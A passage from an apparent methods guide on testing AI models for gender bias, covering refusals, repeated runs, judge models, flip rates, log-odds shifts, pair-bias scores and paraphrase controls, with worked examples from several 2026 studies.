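To see how much the missing answers could change the result, the tester can calculate it twice, first assuming that none of them were "manager" and then that all of them were. In the example with 40 refusals, the share of women called managers would be 30% under the first assumption and 70% under the second. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 20 points in favour of men to 20 points in favour of women, so the remaining answers don't show which gender the model favours. The tester should also report how often the model refused only for the man, only for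 the woman and for both, because refusing to help one gender more often is also a difference in treatment.

REFLECT shows how much refusals can vary with the question. Chen and colleagues discarded 9% of the comparisons on education, 13% of those on income and 35% of those on whom the user would feel comfortable approaching. They found equal retention for men and women, but the pairing design makes a difference harder to detect. Of the 45 pairings made from each photo, 25 contain one man and one woman, so discarding one of these removes one of each. Retention did differ by race, by about 11 percentage points on the question about approaching someone.

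### Treating the picture as the user's

Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by asking about something else. The prompt presents the photo as the user's own ("I've attached my photo") and then makes a request that has nothing to do with the person's looks. They used three tasks:

- **Stories.** The model writes a story about an imaginary person. A second model extracts details such as the character's job, education and personality.
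- **Explanations.** The model explains one of 120 terms from subjects such as physics, computer science and music. A second model sees the explanations given to a man and a woman and picks the more technical one.
- **Exam questions.** The model answers 600 college-level multiple-choice questions, and the researchers compare its accuracy for male and female users.

None of the five models in the table refused any of the sampled prompts. Across 20 models, gender bias scores were much higher for stories than for the other tasks. A score of 0 means that a detail such as a job appears equally often for men and women, and 100 means that it appears for only one gender. GPT-5 scored 14.5, an average split of about 57 to 43, while InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.0, or about 74 to 26.

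Even a fair model would score above 0, because chance makes some details more common for one gender. A job that appeared in only ten stories would score about 25 on average by chance. The scores for exam questions were so low that they may be almost entirely due to chance. GPT-5 scored 0.5, which corresponds to an average accuracy gap of at most one percentage point per subject, with 100 questions in each.

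The story task also doesn't show how the user's photo affects the character's job. A model might give female users female characters, then make those characters nurses because they are women. Hirota and colleagues allow a character's gender to match the user's and count only differences in other details as bias. Comparing stories whose characters have the same gender would show whether the user's photo also affects the job directly.

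This method suits tests of an assistant that can see its users. It doesn't recover the answers the model refused to give about people in pictures, so it can't replace a test of software such as a tool that assesses job applicants. The models' scores on the three tasks were weakly correlated (−0.11 to 0.21), which is another reason not to substitute one kind of test for another. The photos showed different men and women, although the groups had the same mix of ages and races. A tester could instead attach the two versions of an edited portrait.

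### Repeated runs

Some of the variation between identical runs is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a word other than the most probable one. At temperature 0, it should always pick the most probable word.

Even then, the answers can vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers often process requests from many users together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and one different word early in an explanation can lead to a different conclusion. A company may also update a model between runs without changing its name.

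As a test-retest control, the text-only audit *EQUITRIAGE* gave Gemini-3-Flash the same 500 case descriptions twice at temperature 0 and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5. Of the 499 usable pairs of answers, two differed (0.4%), each by one level. Changing the patient's gender and first name changed 11.7% of the same model's answers. The interval for the 0.4% rate extends only to 1.4%, so random variation explains little of the 11.7%, provided that the two runs are comparable despite using different hosting services.

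*EQUITRIAGE* extends this conclusion to all five of its models, but there is reason to doubt it. In a "blind" condition, the audit removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each case and replaced the pronouns with "they". Judging by the published example, this makes the two versions identical. Any difference between the answers would then be random variation, and for some models there was a lot of it:

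| Model | Answers changed by the gender and name swap | Answers changed in the blind condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

The comparison isn't exact, because removing the age may leave the model less certain. But it suggests that DeepSeek and Mistral would have changed about as many answers even if the patient's gender had stayed the same. Nemotron's 63.5% is probably too high to be caused by rounding, so its server may not have applied the temperature setting.

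Gender still seems to have affected DeepSeek's answers. When an answer changed with the swap, the woman received the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. Random variation would not favour one gender like that, and in the blind condition the changes were evenly balanced.

Switching hosting services between runs can also change the answers. For Gemini, changing only the gender altered 19.2% of the answers and changing only the name altered 18.5%, but changing both altered 11.7%. *EQUITRIAGE* suggests that a matching name reinforces the gender and stabilises the answer. However, the audit ran the single changes on a different hosting service from the original cases, which may account for some of the extra altered answers. DeepSeek stayed on one service, and its rates were 11.0% for gender, 9.9% for name and 12.0% for both.

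A tester should therefore send both versions of a picture to the same service, close together in time and in random order. If all the pictures of men were run on Monday and all the pictures of women on Tuesday, the effect of any update in between would look like a gender difference. Sending a sample of identical pictures through every model twice is also worthwhile, because Gemini's 0.4% figure can't be assumed to hold for Nemotron.

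If the model's answers vary, the tester can ask about each version several times and compare how often it gives each answer. Chen and colleagues repeated the salary and education questions five times at temperature 0.7. The distributions of answers for men and women still differed, but some of the differences in average answers were not clearly distinguishable from zero. Repeated runs give a better estimate of how the model responds to those pictures, but they don't increase the number of pictures tested.

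### Examples in the prompt

Testers often include a few worked examples to show the model what kind of answer they want. The results on pronouns showed that examples with people of only one gender can reverse the direction of a model's errors. Xiang and colleagues found that this happens mainly because the model gets worse at recognising the other gender. When the examples showed only men, errors on women rose while errors on men stayed about the same. Examples showing only women had the opposite effect.

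Eight examples showing only women moved all six models towards making relatively more errors on men in photos of two people. The same tendency appeared in caption writing, but it was weaker and less consistent. Standard measures of caption quality barely changed, so a tester who checked only those would miss the problem.

Choosing examples at random doesn't guarantee balance. Xiang and colleagues drew their caption examples from a pool of 538 photos of men and 267 of women, so a random selection would be about two-thirds men. Selecting the examples most similar to the test picture also reflected the pool's imbalance. Their balanced sets always began with a man and ended with a woman, so a model that gives more weight to the last example could still lean towards women.

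If the examples only demonstrate the answer format, pictures without people are safest. Otherwise, the tester should use equal numbers of men and women, reverse their order in half of the runs, and use exactly the same examples for both versions of each test picture. Xiang and colleagues drew five independent sets of examples for each of the random, single-gender and balanced conditions, so one unusual set is less likely to determine the result.

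### Free text and judge models

Testers have to label free-text answers before they can count them. A word list may be enough to find "his" or "her", but deciding whether a reply is condescending takes judgement. Testers increasingly leave that to a second language model, called a judge, which reads each reply and assigns it a label from a fixed list.

A judge that makes the same mistakes for both genders can hide a difference but can't create one. Let f be the share of neutral replies that it wrongly labels biased and m the share of biased replies that it misses. Then:

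$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - f - m) \times \text{true gap}$$

With f = 5% and m = 15%, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. Mistakes that depend on gender are more dangerous. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of neutral replies about men and 6% of those about women, the measured gap will be 4 points even if no reply is biased.

Hirota and colleagues didn't tell the judge model which user had received which explanation, and they randomised the order of the explanations. The judge agreed with human evaluators on which explanation was more technical in 97 of 100 cases. Two other judge models, used to extract the details from the stories, ranked the tested models almost identically. A reply's own words can still reveal gender, so a tester should replace names and pronouns with neutral ones where this doesn't destroy the meaning.

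Untidy writing can also mislead a judge model. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, took 3,822 written answers to questions such as which of two employees lacked stamina, given only that one of them was exhausted by noon. They had four judge models decide whether each answer pointed to one of the two people or to neither. Then they added typos or informal spellings, or removed punctuation, and had the models judge again. Verdicts changed from "neither" to one of the two people far more often than the reverse, up to 120 times as often.

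Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole answer to see that it is neutral, whereas a fragment that survives the noise, such as one person's name, can be enough to make it seem biased. The strength of the effect varied by judge. At realistic noise levels, Llama-3.1-8B changed 4 to 12% of its verdicts, GPT-5.4 about 2%, and Gemma-4-12B 0.7 to 1.8%. The imbalance was statistically significant for three of the four judges.

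The study used only text, and the false verdicts were concentrated in questions about religion, disability, social class and sexual orientation rather than gender. It measured whether the verdicts changed, not whether the original ones were correct. Typos are unlikely to affect many audits because most vision-language models make few of them. The finding matters more when replies contain slang, come from a speech transcript or are cut off, particularly if such replies are more common for one gender.

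The best safeguard is to have people label a random sample of replies about men and about women, without seeing the pictures or the judge's labels. The sample should include plenty of replies that the judge labeled neutral, since checking only the flagged ones would not reveal replies it should have flagged. The tester can then calculate the judge's error rates for each gender and, if the rates differ, correct the result or choose another judge.

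## Scoring the answers: consistency, direction and size

Two reasonable scores can give opposite impressions of the same set of answers. In an invented example, a model answers a two-option question about each of 200 image pairs, and the right answer is the same for the man and the woman in each pair.

| | Right for the woman | Wrong for the woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the man | 140 | 22 | 162 |
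| Wrong for the man | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

The model is right about 81% of the men (162 of 200) and 77% of the women (154 of 200), so the accuracy gap is 4 percentage points. Whether chance alone could produce such a gap is a matter for the section on noise. The gap comes entirely from the discordant pairs, on which the model is right for one version and wrong for the other. If b is the number of pairs on which it is right only for the man, c the number on which it is right only for the woman, and n the number of all pairs, then

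$$\text{accuracy gap} = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{22 - 14}{200} = 4\%, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b + c}{n} = \frac{22 + 14}{200} = 18\%$$

The flip rate is more than four times the gap because it counts every flip, while flips in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. If the 36 discordant pairs had split 18 to 18, accuracy would have been 79% for both genders and the gap would have been zero, with just as many changed answers. At 79% accuracy, 84 of the 400 answers are wrong, and each flipped pair on a two-option question contains exactly one wrong answer. Up to 84 pairs (42%) could therefore flip without any difference in accuracy between the genders.

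Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this kind of cancellation in text-only tests. They tested models on exam questions with and without thousands of nonsense words in front. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the added words raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 0.3 points, which looks like stability. But its chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by an average of 2.4 points, and in the worst-affected tenth of the questions it fell by 10 points. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by 3.6 points overall and by 47 points in the worst-affected tenth.

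A low flip rate can mislead too, so flip rates need an accuracy figure beside them. A model that picks the wrong option for both versions of all 200 pictures has a flip rate of zero and an accuracy gap of zero. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studied how text-only models change their answers when the options are reordered. It found that one remedy reduced the changes partly by making the models settle on the same wrong option.

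With three or more options, the tester should count flips by comparing the model's answers, not by comparing whether each was right or wrong. In the example, the model gets both versions wrong in 24 pairs. With only two options, it must have given the same wrong answer twice, but with more, it might have called the man a plumber and the woman a florist when both were electricians, and the true flip rate could be as high as 30%.

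### Which way the answers change

Of the 36 flips in the example, 22 favour the man and 14 the woman. The net lean is the difference divided by the number of flips, here 8/36 or 22%, and it links the two scores above:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{b+c}{n} \times \frac{b-c}{b+c}, \qquad 4\% = 18\% \times 22\%$$

A model that changed its answer on only eight pairs, always in the man's favour, would have the same 4-point gap, but its flip rate would be 4% and its lean 100%. The original model is unstable and leans only slightly towards men, so someone trying to fix it would probably try something different first.

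Ok and colleagues show that a common score for option-order bias splits in the same way, into a flip rate and a measure of how unevenly the changed answers are spread across the letters. They compared two remedies across 41 versions of open models. Correcting for a model's bias towards a particular letter mainly reduced the unevenness. Asking each question with the options in one order and in reverse, then combining the probabilities, mainly reduced the flip rate, by about a third. Both remedies roughly halved the variation in accuracy with the position of the right answer, so that score alone would not have shown the difference between them.

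Ranking models by flip rate can also be misleading, because a model that flips less often can disadvantage one gender more. In the text-only triage audit *EQUITRIAGE*, the flip rate was 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super and 12.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But Nemotron's flips nearly balanced, with women getting the less urgent rating 0.92 times as often as men, while in DeepSeek's flips women got it 2.15 times as often. Multiplying flip rate by lean gives a net disadvantage for women in 4.4% of DeepSeek's cases and for men in 1.8% of Nemotron's. If the concern is that women will wait longer, DeepSeek is the worse model. A group measure could have failed to show this, because DeepSeek's ratings matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for men and women.

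A model that rarely changes its answer when the gender is swapped can still make most of its changes in the same direction. In the text-only benchmark *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), seven models changed about 6% of their decisions on average, but 69% to 99% of those changes, depending on the model, went in the direction labelled female.

Some studies also report conditional flip rates, which divide the flips by the number of pairs that started with a given answer. These can be misleading. In the invented example, the model does worse with women, because replacing the man with the woman makes 22 right answers wrong and only 14 wrong answers right. But the 22 are 14% of the 162 answers that started right, while the 14 are 37% of the 38 that started wrong, so the rates give the impression that the model does better with women. Because the two groups differ so much in size,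 the tester should compare the counts.

### Phi and mutual information

Two other measures describe how closely the results for the two versions go together. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no variables, here whether the model is right about the man and whether it is right about the woman:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{11}p_{00} - p_{10}p_{01}}{\sqrt{p_{1\cdot}\,p_{0\cdot}\,p_{\cdot 1}\,p_{\cdot 0}}} = \frac{0.70 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.07}{\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.19 \times 0.77 \times 0.23}} \approx 0.46$$

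The first subscript is 1 if the model is right about the man and 0 if it is wrong, and the second is the same for the woman. A dot means either value. A phi of 1 means the two results always match, 0 means neither helps predict the other, and −1 means they are always opposite.

Mutual information measures how much the result for one version reveals about the result for the other:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p_{ab} \log_2 \frac{p_{ab}}{p_{a\cdot}\,p_{\cdot b}} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

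Given the accuracies in the example, mutual information can't exceed 0.70 bits. A higher value means a closer relationship, but the measure has no sign, so it can't distinguish results that always match from results that are always opposite.

Neither measure shows which gender benefits. Exchanging the 22 and the 14 in the table leaves both unchanged. Both also fail when the results hardly vary. If the model is right about everyone, phi is zero divided by zero, and mutual information is zero, the value that normally indicates no relationship. *Compared to What?* reports this problem for a medical question that a model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases. In simulations based on those answers, neither measure detected an effect of any size.

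The value of phi also depends on what the tester codes as 1. Suppose the options are "doctor" and "nurse", and each is the right answer for half the pairs in every cell of the table. If 1 means "the model chose doctor" instead of "the model was right", the same 400 answers give a phi of 0.64. For most gender-swap tests, the four counts in the table are more useful than either coefficient, and a reader can calculate both coefficients from them.

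### When the probability moves but the answer stays the same

Suppose the question is "Is this person a surgeon?" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 95% for the man and 85% for the woman. If it always gives the more probable answer, it answers "yes" both times. The answer does not flip and accuracy does not change, although the probability of "no" triples from 5% to 15%.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence registers such shifts. It compares each set of answer probabilities, P for the man and Q for the woman, with their average M:

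$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

Here P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10), which gives a divergence of 0.021. If the probability of "yes" had instead fallen from 0.55 to 0.45, the divergence would have been only 0.007, but the answer would have flipped. The first change is larger by this measure, yet it does not add to the flip rate because the answer stays "yes".

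The divergence has no direction, so it would be the same if the model had been surer about the woman. Studies also calculate it differently, so their results aren't comparable. *Compared to What?* calculates the divergence for each pair of prompts and averages the results. Chen and colleagues first pool the answers by gender, then compare each gender with everyone. Pooling can hide answers that flip in opposite directions, because they cancel out, and comparing with everyone gives smaller numbers. If 60% of the answers about men and 40% of those about women are "yes", the divergence between men and women is 0.029, but between men and everyone it is 0.007.

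For direction as well as size, the tester can compare the log-odds of "yes". In the surgeon example, they fall from 2.94 to 1.73, a change of −1.21. *Compared to What?* estimates the average change with a regression:

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

For each case i, Δ is the score after the swap minus the score before it, d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and ε is whatever the direction of the swap doesn't explain. The sign of β shows which gender the model favours. With one swap per case, the estimate of β is the average score for the female versions minus the average for the male versions.

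This measure can reveal an effect that hardly changes any answers. *Compared to What?* gave Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, far more than chance would explain. The gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

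The two results are compatible because the model was usually very sure of its answer. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20. If they follow a bell curve centred on zero, only about 1% of the biographies are close enough to zero for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer. Gender clearly influenced the model, but this would rarely matter to someone who used only the model's answers to this question. The same shift would be more serious in a task with many borderline cases, where it would reduce a 50% probability to 38%.

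A signed average can also miss bias, because opposite effects cancel. If the model favours men as surgeons and women as nurses to the same degree, the average effect of gender on the right answer is zero. The tester should estimate the effect for each occupation separately, or score every answer by whether it fits the stereotype.

For answers in dollars, the simplest signed measure is the difference in average pay. For ordered categories, a percentage gap depends on how the levels are numbered. Chen and colleagues number the four levels of education from 1 to 4 and report gaps as percentages of the average. If men average 2.2 and women 2.0 on that scale, the gap is about 10%, but numbering the levels from 0 to 3 would make it about 20%. The difference is 0.2 levels on either scale.

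### Win rates in forced choice

When the model has to choose between two pictures, the natural score is the win rate. Chen and colleagues define a group's win rate as the number of comparisons in which the model picks someone from that group, divided by the number in which anyone from the group appears.

That formula can mislead when applied to gender, because the 45 pairings from each photo include ten of two men and ten of two women as well as 25 mixed ones. A man always wins a pairing of two men, so a model with no preference would give men a win rate of (10 + 12.5)/35, or 64%. Women would have the same rate, so the baseline for judging bias is 64% rather than 50%. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their main gender comparison by using only pairings of a man and a woman of the same race, for which the baseline is 50%. Like any forced-choice result, the win rate still doesn't measure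 how large the preference is.

### Pair bias and the combined score

GenderBias-VL, the benchmark of generated workers, needs a score for stereotyping across two jobs. Xiao and colleagues start with pictures of one job, such as chief executive, and take the probability of the right answer for the male version minus that for the female version. They average this over the pictures, do the same for pictures of the female-dominated job, and halve the difference:

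$$B_{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{bias}(\text{male-dominated job}) - \text{bias}(\text{female-dominated job})\right]$$

A positive score means the model associates the male-dominated job more strongly with men. Two invented models illustrate what the score measures. The figures are the probabilities of the right answer.

| | Chief executive: man / woman | Secretary: man / woman | Average: man / woman | Pair bias |
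|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% / 70% | 60% / 80% | 75% / 75% | 20 points |
| Model B | 90% / 70% | 80% / 60% | 85% / 65% | 0 |

Model A stereotypes both jobs, but its average score is the same for men and women, so an overall accuracy gap would probably not reveal the stereotyping. Model B does worse for women in both jobs, but its pair bias is zero. A tester needs both measures to find both problems.

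The single bias figure that Xiao and colleagues give for each model ignores the sign of the pair bias. This loses the direction, and it also turns random error into apparent bias, a problem that matters most in small benchmarks. They then combine bias with accuracy:

$$\text{combined score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - |B_{\text{pair}}|)$$

The score should include accuracy because otherwise a model that guesses at random, and so has no bias, would come top. Accuracy also matters when judging remedies for bias, since a bias score alone can reward a method that makes the model wrong about everyone. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) used GenderBias-VL to compare several remedies on newer models such as Qwen3-VL. In one example, a picture of a legal secretary, the study's own method cut the difference between the male and female versions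 from 16 points to 7. A rival method lowered the probability of the right answer on the original picture to 16%.

But multiplying the two figures hides how much each contributed to the score. On the combined test, which changes both the picture and the wording, RLHF-V scored 67 and LLaVA-1.6-13B scored 66. RLHF-V scored higher despite having more than twice the bias (7.0 points against 3.3) because it was more accurate (72% against 68%). Accuracy largely determines the ranking because it varied from about 50% to 78% between models, while average bias never exceeded 7 points on this test. At the top of that accuracy range, a model that gained 5 points of accuracy could become almost 6 points more biased without lowering its score.

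For a single occupation pair, though, the combined score can fall below the 50 that a coin toss would get. In the most biased case, dentist and dental hygienist, the model was right 71% of the time with a bias of 37 points, which gave it a combined score of 44. A coin toss may be preferable for some decisions, but that depends on how much harm errors and unequal treatment would do. The formula gives the two a fixed relative weight regardless of that harm, so reporting accuracy and bias separately is more informative.

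### What a neutral third version adds

Comparing a man with a woman can't show whether the model penalises one or favours the other, but a third version that doesn't reveal the person's gender can help. The clearest example, *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026), uses text. It took 8,243 short political statements from a fact-checking website and gave each speaker three alternative job titles, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Six models had to label each statement true or false.

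Five of the models leaned clearly in one direction. For each model, the table shows the percentage of statements it labelled false under the first title minus the percentage under the second. "None" means no statistically significant difference.

| Model | Male vs neutral | Female vs neutral | Male vs female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | +3.3 | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +2.6 | None | +2.3 |
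| Llama-3.2 3B | None | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | −1.0 | None | −0.8 |
| Qwen-3 14B | −1.0 | None | −0.7 |

The last column shows that the first three models were each 2.2 or 2.3 points more sceptical of men than of women, but the gap arose differently in each. Compared with their responses to a speaker whose title didn't state a gender, Llama-3.1 was more sceptical of men, Llama-3.2 was more trusting of women, and Gemma was more sceptical of both, but much more so of men.

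With three versions and two possible verdicts, any disagreement leaves one version on its own. Chalehchaleh and colleagues count how often each version is the odd one out. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the odd one out was the male title for 3.0% of the statements, the female title for 3.5% and the neutral title for 7.4%. The first two figures add up to the flip rate between men and women, 6.5%, the lowest of the six models. All three add up to 13.9%, the share of statements with any disagreement. Across the models, that share ranged from 9.8% to 35.1%. It is always at least as high as the flip rate between any two of the versions, so comparing it with the flip rate from an ordinary gender swap would be unfair.

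Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit gender words trigger GPT-4.1 Mini's safety training and make its answers more consistent. The answers may also be more consistent because "Male U.S. Representative" and "Female U.S. Representative" are both unusual phrases, which resemble each other more than either resembles the plain title. The models also chose their words partly at random, so some verdicts would have changed between two runs with the same title. This randomness affects the flip rates much more than it affects the differences in the table, where changes in opposite directions cancel.

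A neutral picture is harder to make than a neutral job title. A tester can obscure the person or use an androgynous face, but the model may still assign a gender, as models did with Marin-Llobet and colleagues' faceless hairdressers. If the results for the neutral version match those for the man, the model may be treating women differently from everyone else, or it may have classified the neutral figure as a man. Asking the model separately what gender the person appears to be will help distinguish these explanations. The male and female versions are enough for most audits, and a neutral one is worth adding when the tester has already found a difference and wants to explain it.

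### Which measures to report

Which score to use depends on the question. The four counts belong in every report on questions with fixed answers, because a reader can calculate most of the other scores from them.

| What the tester wants to know | Main measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model less accurate for one gender? | Accuracy gap | Accuracy for each gender |
| How often does the answer change? | Flip rate | Accuracy, and the flip rate under a harmless edit |
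| Whom do the changes favour? | Number of flips in each direction | Total number of pairs |
| Does it stereotype occupations? | Pair bias, keeping the sign | Accuracy for each gender and job |
| How far do its probabilities move? | Average signed change in log-odds | Jensen-Shannon divergence, in case opposite shifts cancel |
| Which of two people does it prefer? | Win rate in mixed pairings | Ties and refusals |
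| Does it recommend unequal pay? | Average difference in dollars | Differences for each occupation |

Many commercial services don't reveal the model's probabilities, which rules out the exact log-odds and the divergence for each pair. The tester can still calculate the other measures, but pair bias then has to use the answers alone. Xiao and colleagues do this by counting a chosen option as 1 and a rejected one as 0. They scored several open models both ways on the image-only test:

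| Model | Bias from probabilities (points) | Bias from answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 7.2 | 9.9 |

Measuring bias by counting answers instead of using probabilities nearly halved the score of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which almost always picked the same letter, and raised InstructBLIP's by three-quarters. Counting treats a small shift in probability as a complete change of answer if it crosses 50%, and ignores a large shift that doesn't. A commercial model's bias measured from answers therefore shouldn't be compared with an open model's bias measured from probabilities.

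The tester can recover some of the lost information by asking the same question many times and using the share of "yes" answers as an estimate of the probability. The temperature should be 1, because lower settings inflate the probability of the likelier answer. At 0.5, for example, probabilities of 95% and 85% become 99.7% and 97.0%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.7.

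For a single image pair, the tester would need about 70 answers per version before a drop from 95% to 85% was twice its standard error. Averages over many pairs need fewer per pair, but measures that ignore direction count random variation as an effect. If the true probability is 50% for both versions, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 12.5 points on average.

Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers per question in each condition. To estimate this noise floor, they repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the same condition and measured how much the sets differed. They then subtracted this estimate from the observed change. A tester can do the same with repeated answers about one version of each picture. The average signed difference in "yes" answers doesn't need this correction, because random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

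## Comparing the gender swap with harmless edits

A flip rate of 18% doesn't show that a model responds to gender, because some models change many of their answers after almost any change to the picture. To tell the difference, the tester makes a harmless edit to the same pictures, such as mirroring them, and counts how often the answer changes then. The excess flip rate is what remains:

$$\text{excess flip rate} = \text{flip rate under the gender swap} - \text{flip rate under the harmless edit}$$

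Harmless edits to a photo can change a model's answers. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B, multiple-choice questions about ordinary photos before and after altering them slightly. They always took the option with the highest probability, so the changes did not come from random sampling. Shifting the photo changed 6.2% of the answers, padding or cropping it changed 6.5%, and rotating it changed 12.2%. A gender swap that changed 7% of this model's answers would therefore have about as much effect as shifting the photo slightly.

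Much larger models also react to such edits. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made the pictures in a set of physics questions slightly lighter or darker. GPT-5.5 then changed its answer to 9.6% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 to 21.7%. But each question had 15 altered pictures, and a question seems to have counted as changed if the answer changed for even one of them. The average rate per altered picture could therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to 9.6% for GPT-5.5, and from 1.4% to 21.7% for Claude.

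The measured effect of harmless edits depends heavily on whether changed answers are counted per edit or per photo. In Wani and colleagues' test, 7.9% of the individual edits changed the answer, but at least one edit changed the answer for 37.6% of the photos. A tester who compares one gender swap with "any of several harmless edits" will almost always conclude that gender doesn't matter. The fair comparison is with one harmless edit, or with the average of several.

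### Gender swaps and paraphrases

The most thorough study of this kind is *Compared to What?*, which tested only text models. The researchers took 919 exam questions about a patient's diagnosis, leaving out those in which gender was clinically relevant. They made two new versions of each question. One swapped every gendered word, and the other paraphrased a single sentence. They gave all the versions to two models derived from DeepSeek-R1:

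| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | Excess | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of an excess at least this large if the gender swap had no more effect than the paraphrase. For the smaller model, the excess is about seven questions, which chance could easily produce. This doesn't rule out an effect of gender. A p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true excess could be as high as 3.4 points.

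The larger model responded more to gender than to paraphrasing, and a comparison of its answer probabilities supports this (p = 0.016). But the paraphrase changed four-fifths as many answers as the gender swap, so the 7.4% alone would greatly overstate the effect of gender.

### Compound treatments

Every edit changes more than the factor being tested. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and a model may react to either. Researchers in causal inference call this a compound treatment, an intervention that combines the factor of interest with something else.

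The tester could also make the change in several ways, such as writing "28F" instead of "28M" or changing the pronouns throughout. If these edits have different effects on the answer, there is no single "effect of gender" to measure. *Compared to What?* estimates how much an edit unrelated to gender would change the answer, rather than trying to find an edit that changes only gender. It treats only the remaining change as possible evidence of a response to gender.

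This comparison works only if the two edits are similar in size. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether patients could manage their problem at home. Paraphrasing 5% of the text's tokens (words or pieces of words) changed 6% of its answers, while paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. So a gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens would look harmless beside a paraphrase that changes 40%.

GPT-5.2 therefore rewrote each text until the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the share that the gender swap had changed, or as close as possible without exceeding it. In one message of 58 tokens, the gender swap changed one token, so the matching paraphrase changed only "somewhat" to "fairly". For edits that changed or removed gender, 98% of the paraphrases met the target.

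### Does an earlier finding survive?

The researchers then re-examined MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. The original study had concluded that changes to gender and writing style affected language models more than they did human experts. The new analysis covered four changes: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the writing hesitant and making it more emotional. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient, and the researchers used five measures to compare these answers with the models' answers to paraphrased descriptions.

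Five of the 120 tests were significant after a correction for the number of tests. All five involved emotional writing and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

These results are weaker evidence against a gender effect than the number of tests suggests. Half of the 120 tests were about gender, but they all reused the same 100 patients. On one of the three questions, the smaller model nearly always answered "yes", so its answer could rarely flip. The results support only the conclusion that the original study hadn't established a response specific to gender.

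Comparing the gender swap only with repeated runs of the same prompt would not have been enough. Of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 produced more variation than repeated runs, including two gender swaps with the larger model. Only two of the 14 also produced more variation than the paraphrases, and neither involved gender. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to two.

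### Positive and negative controls

The method might find so few effects because it is insensitive. To check this, the researchers used a positive control, a case in which the answer ought to change. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%, while the paraphrases changed almost none of the answers.

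The negative control was to make the patient one year older, which should have no effect, and ask the same question about gender. With the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). With the larger model, none was significant.

The method can therefore detect a very large effect and doesn't often produce false alarms. Neither control shows that the method could detect a modest effect in 100 cases. In simulations, measures based on the model's probabilities detected moderate effects well, but the flip rate mostly missed them.

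The professor-or-nurse test is more informative because gender had a clear effect there, even though the swap caused only 0.7 points more flips than a paraphrase in Qwen3-32B. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the swap caused only 0.3 points more flips than a paraphrase in the smaller Qwen3-8B, which was not significant (p = 0.09). But making the person female lowered that model's log-odds of "professor" by 0.55, far too consistently to be chance, so a tester who looked only at excess flips could have missed a real bias.

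### Is a paraphrase too strict a control?

A paraphrase may change the meaning. If a patient's ache goes from "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense", a careful doctor might treat it as more serious, and so might a model. The paraphrase's flip rate would then include some justified changes, and the gender swap's flip rate would have to exceed a baseline that is too high.

*Compared to What?* concedes this point. The demanding comparison makes a positive result more convincing, since the effect of gender stood out even against it. But a negative result becomes less convincing, because a gender swap that causes no more flips than a paraphrase may still have an effect of its own.

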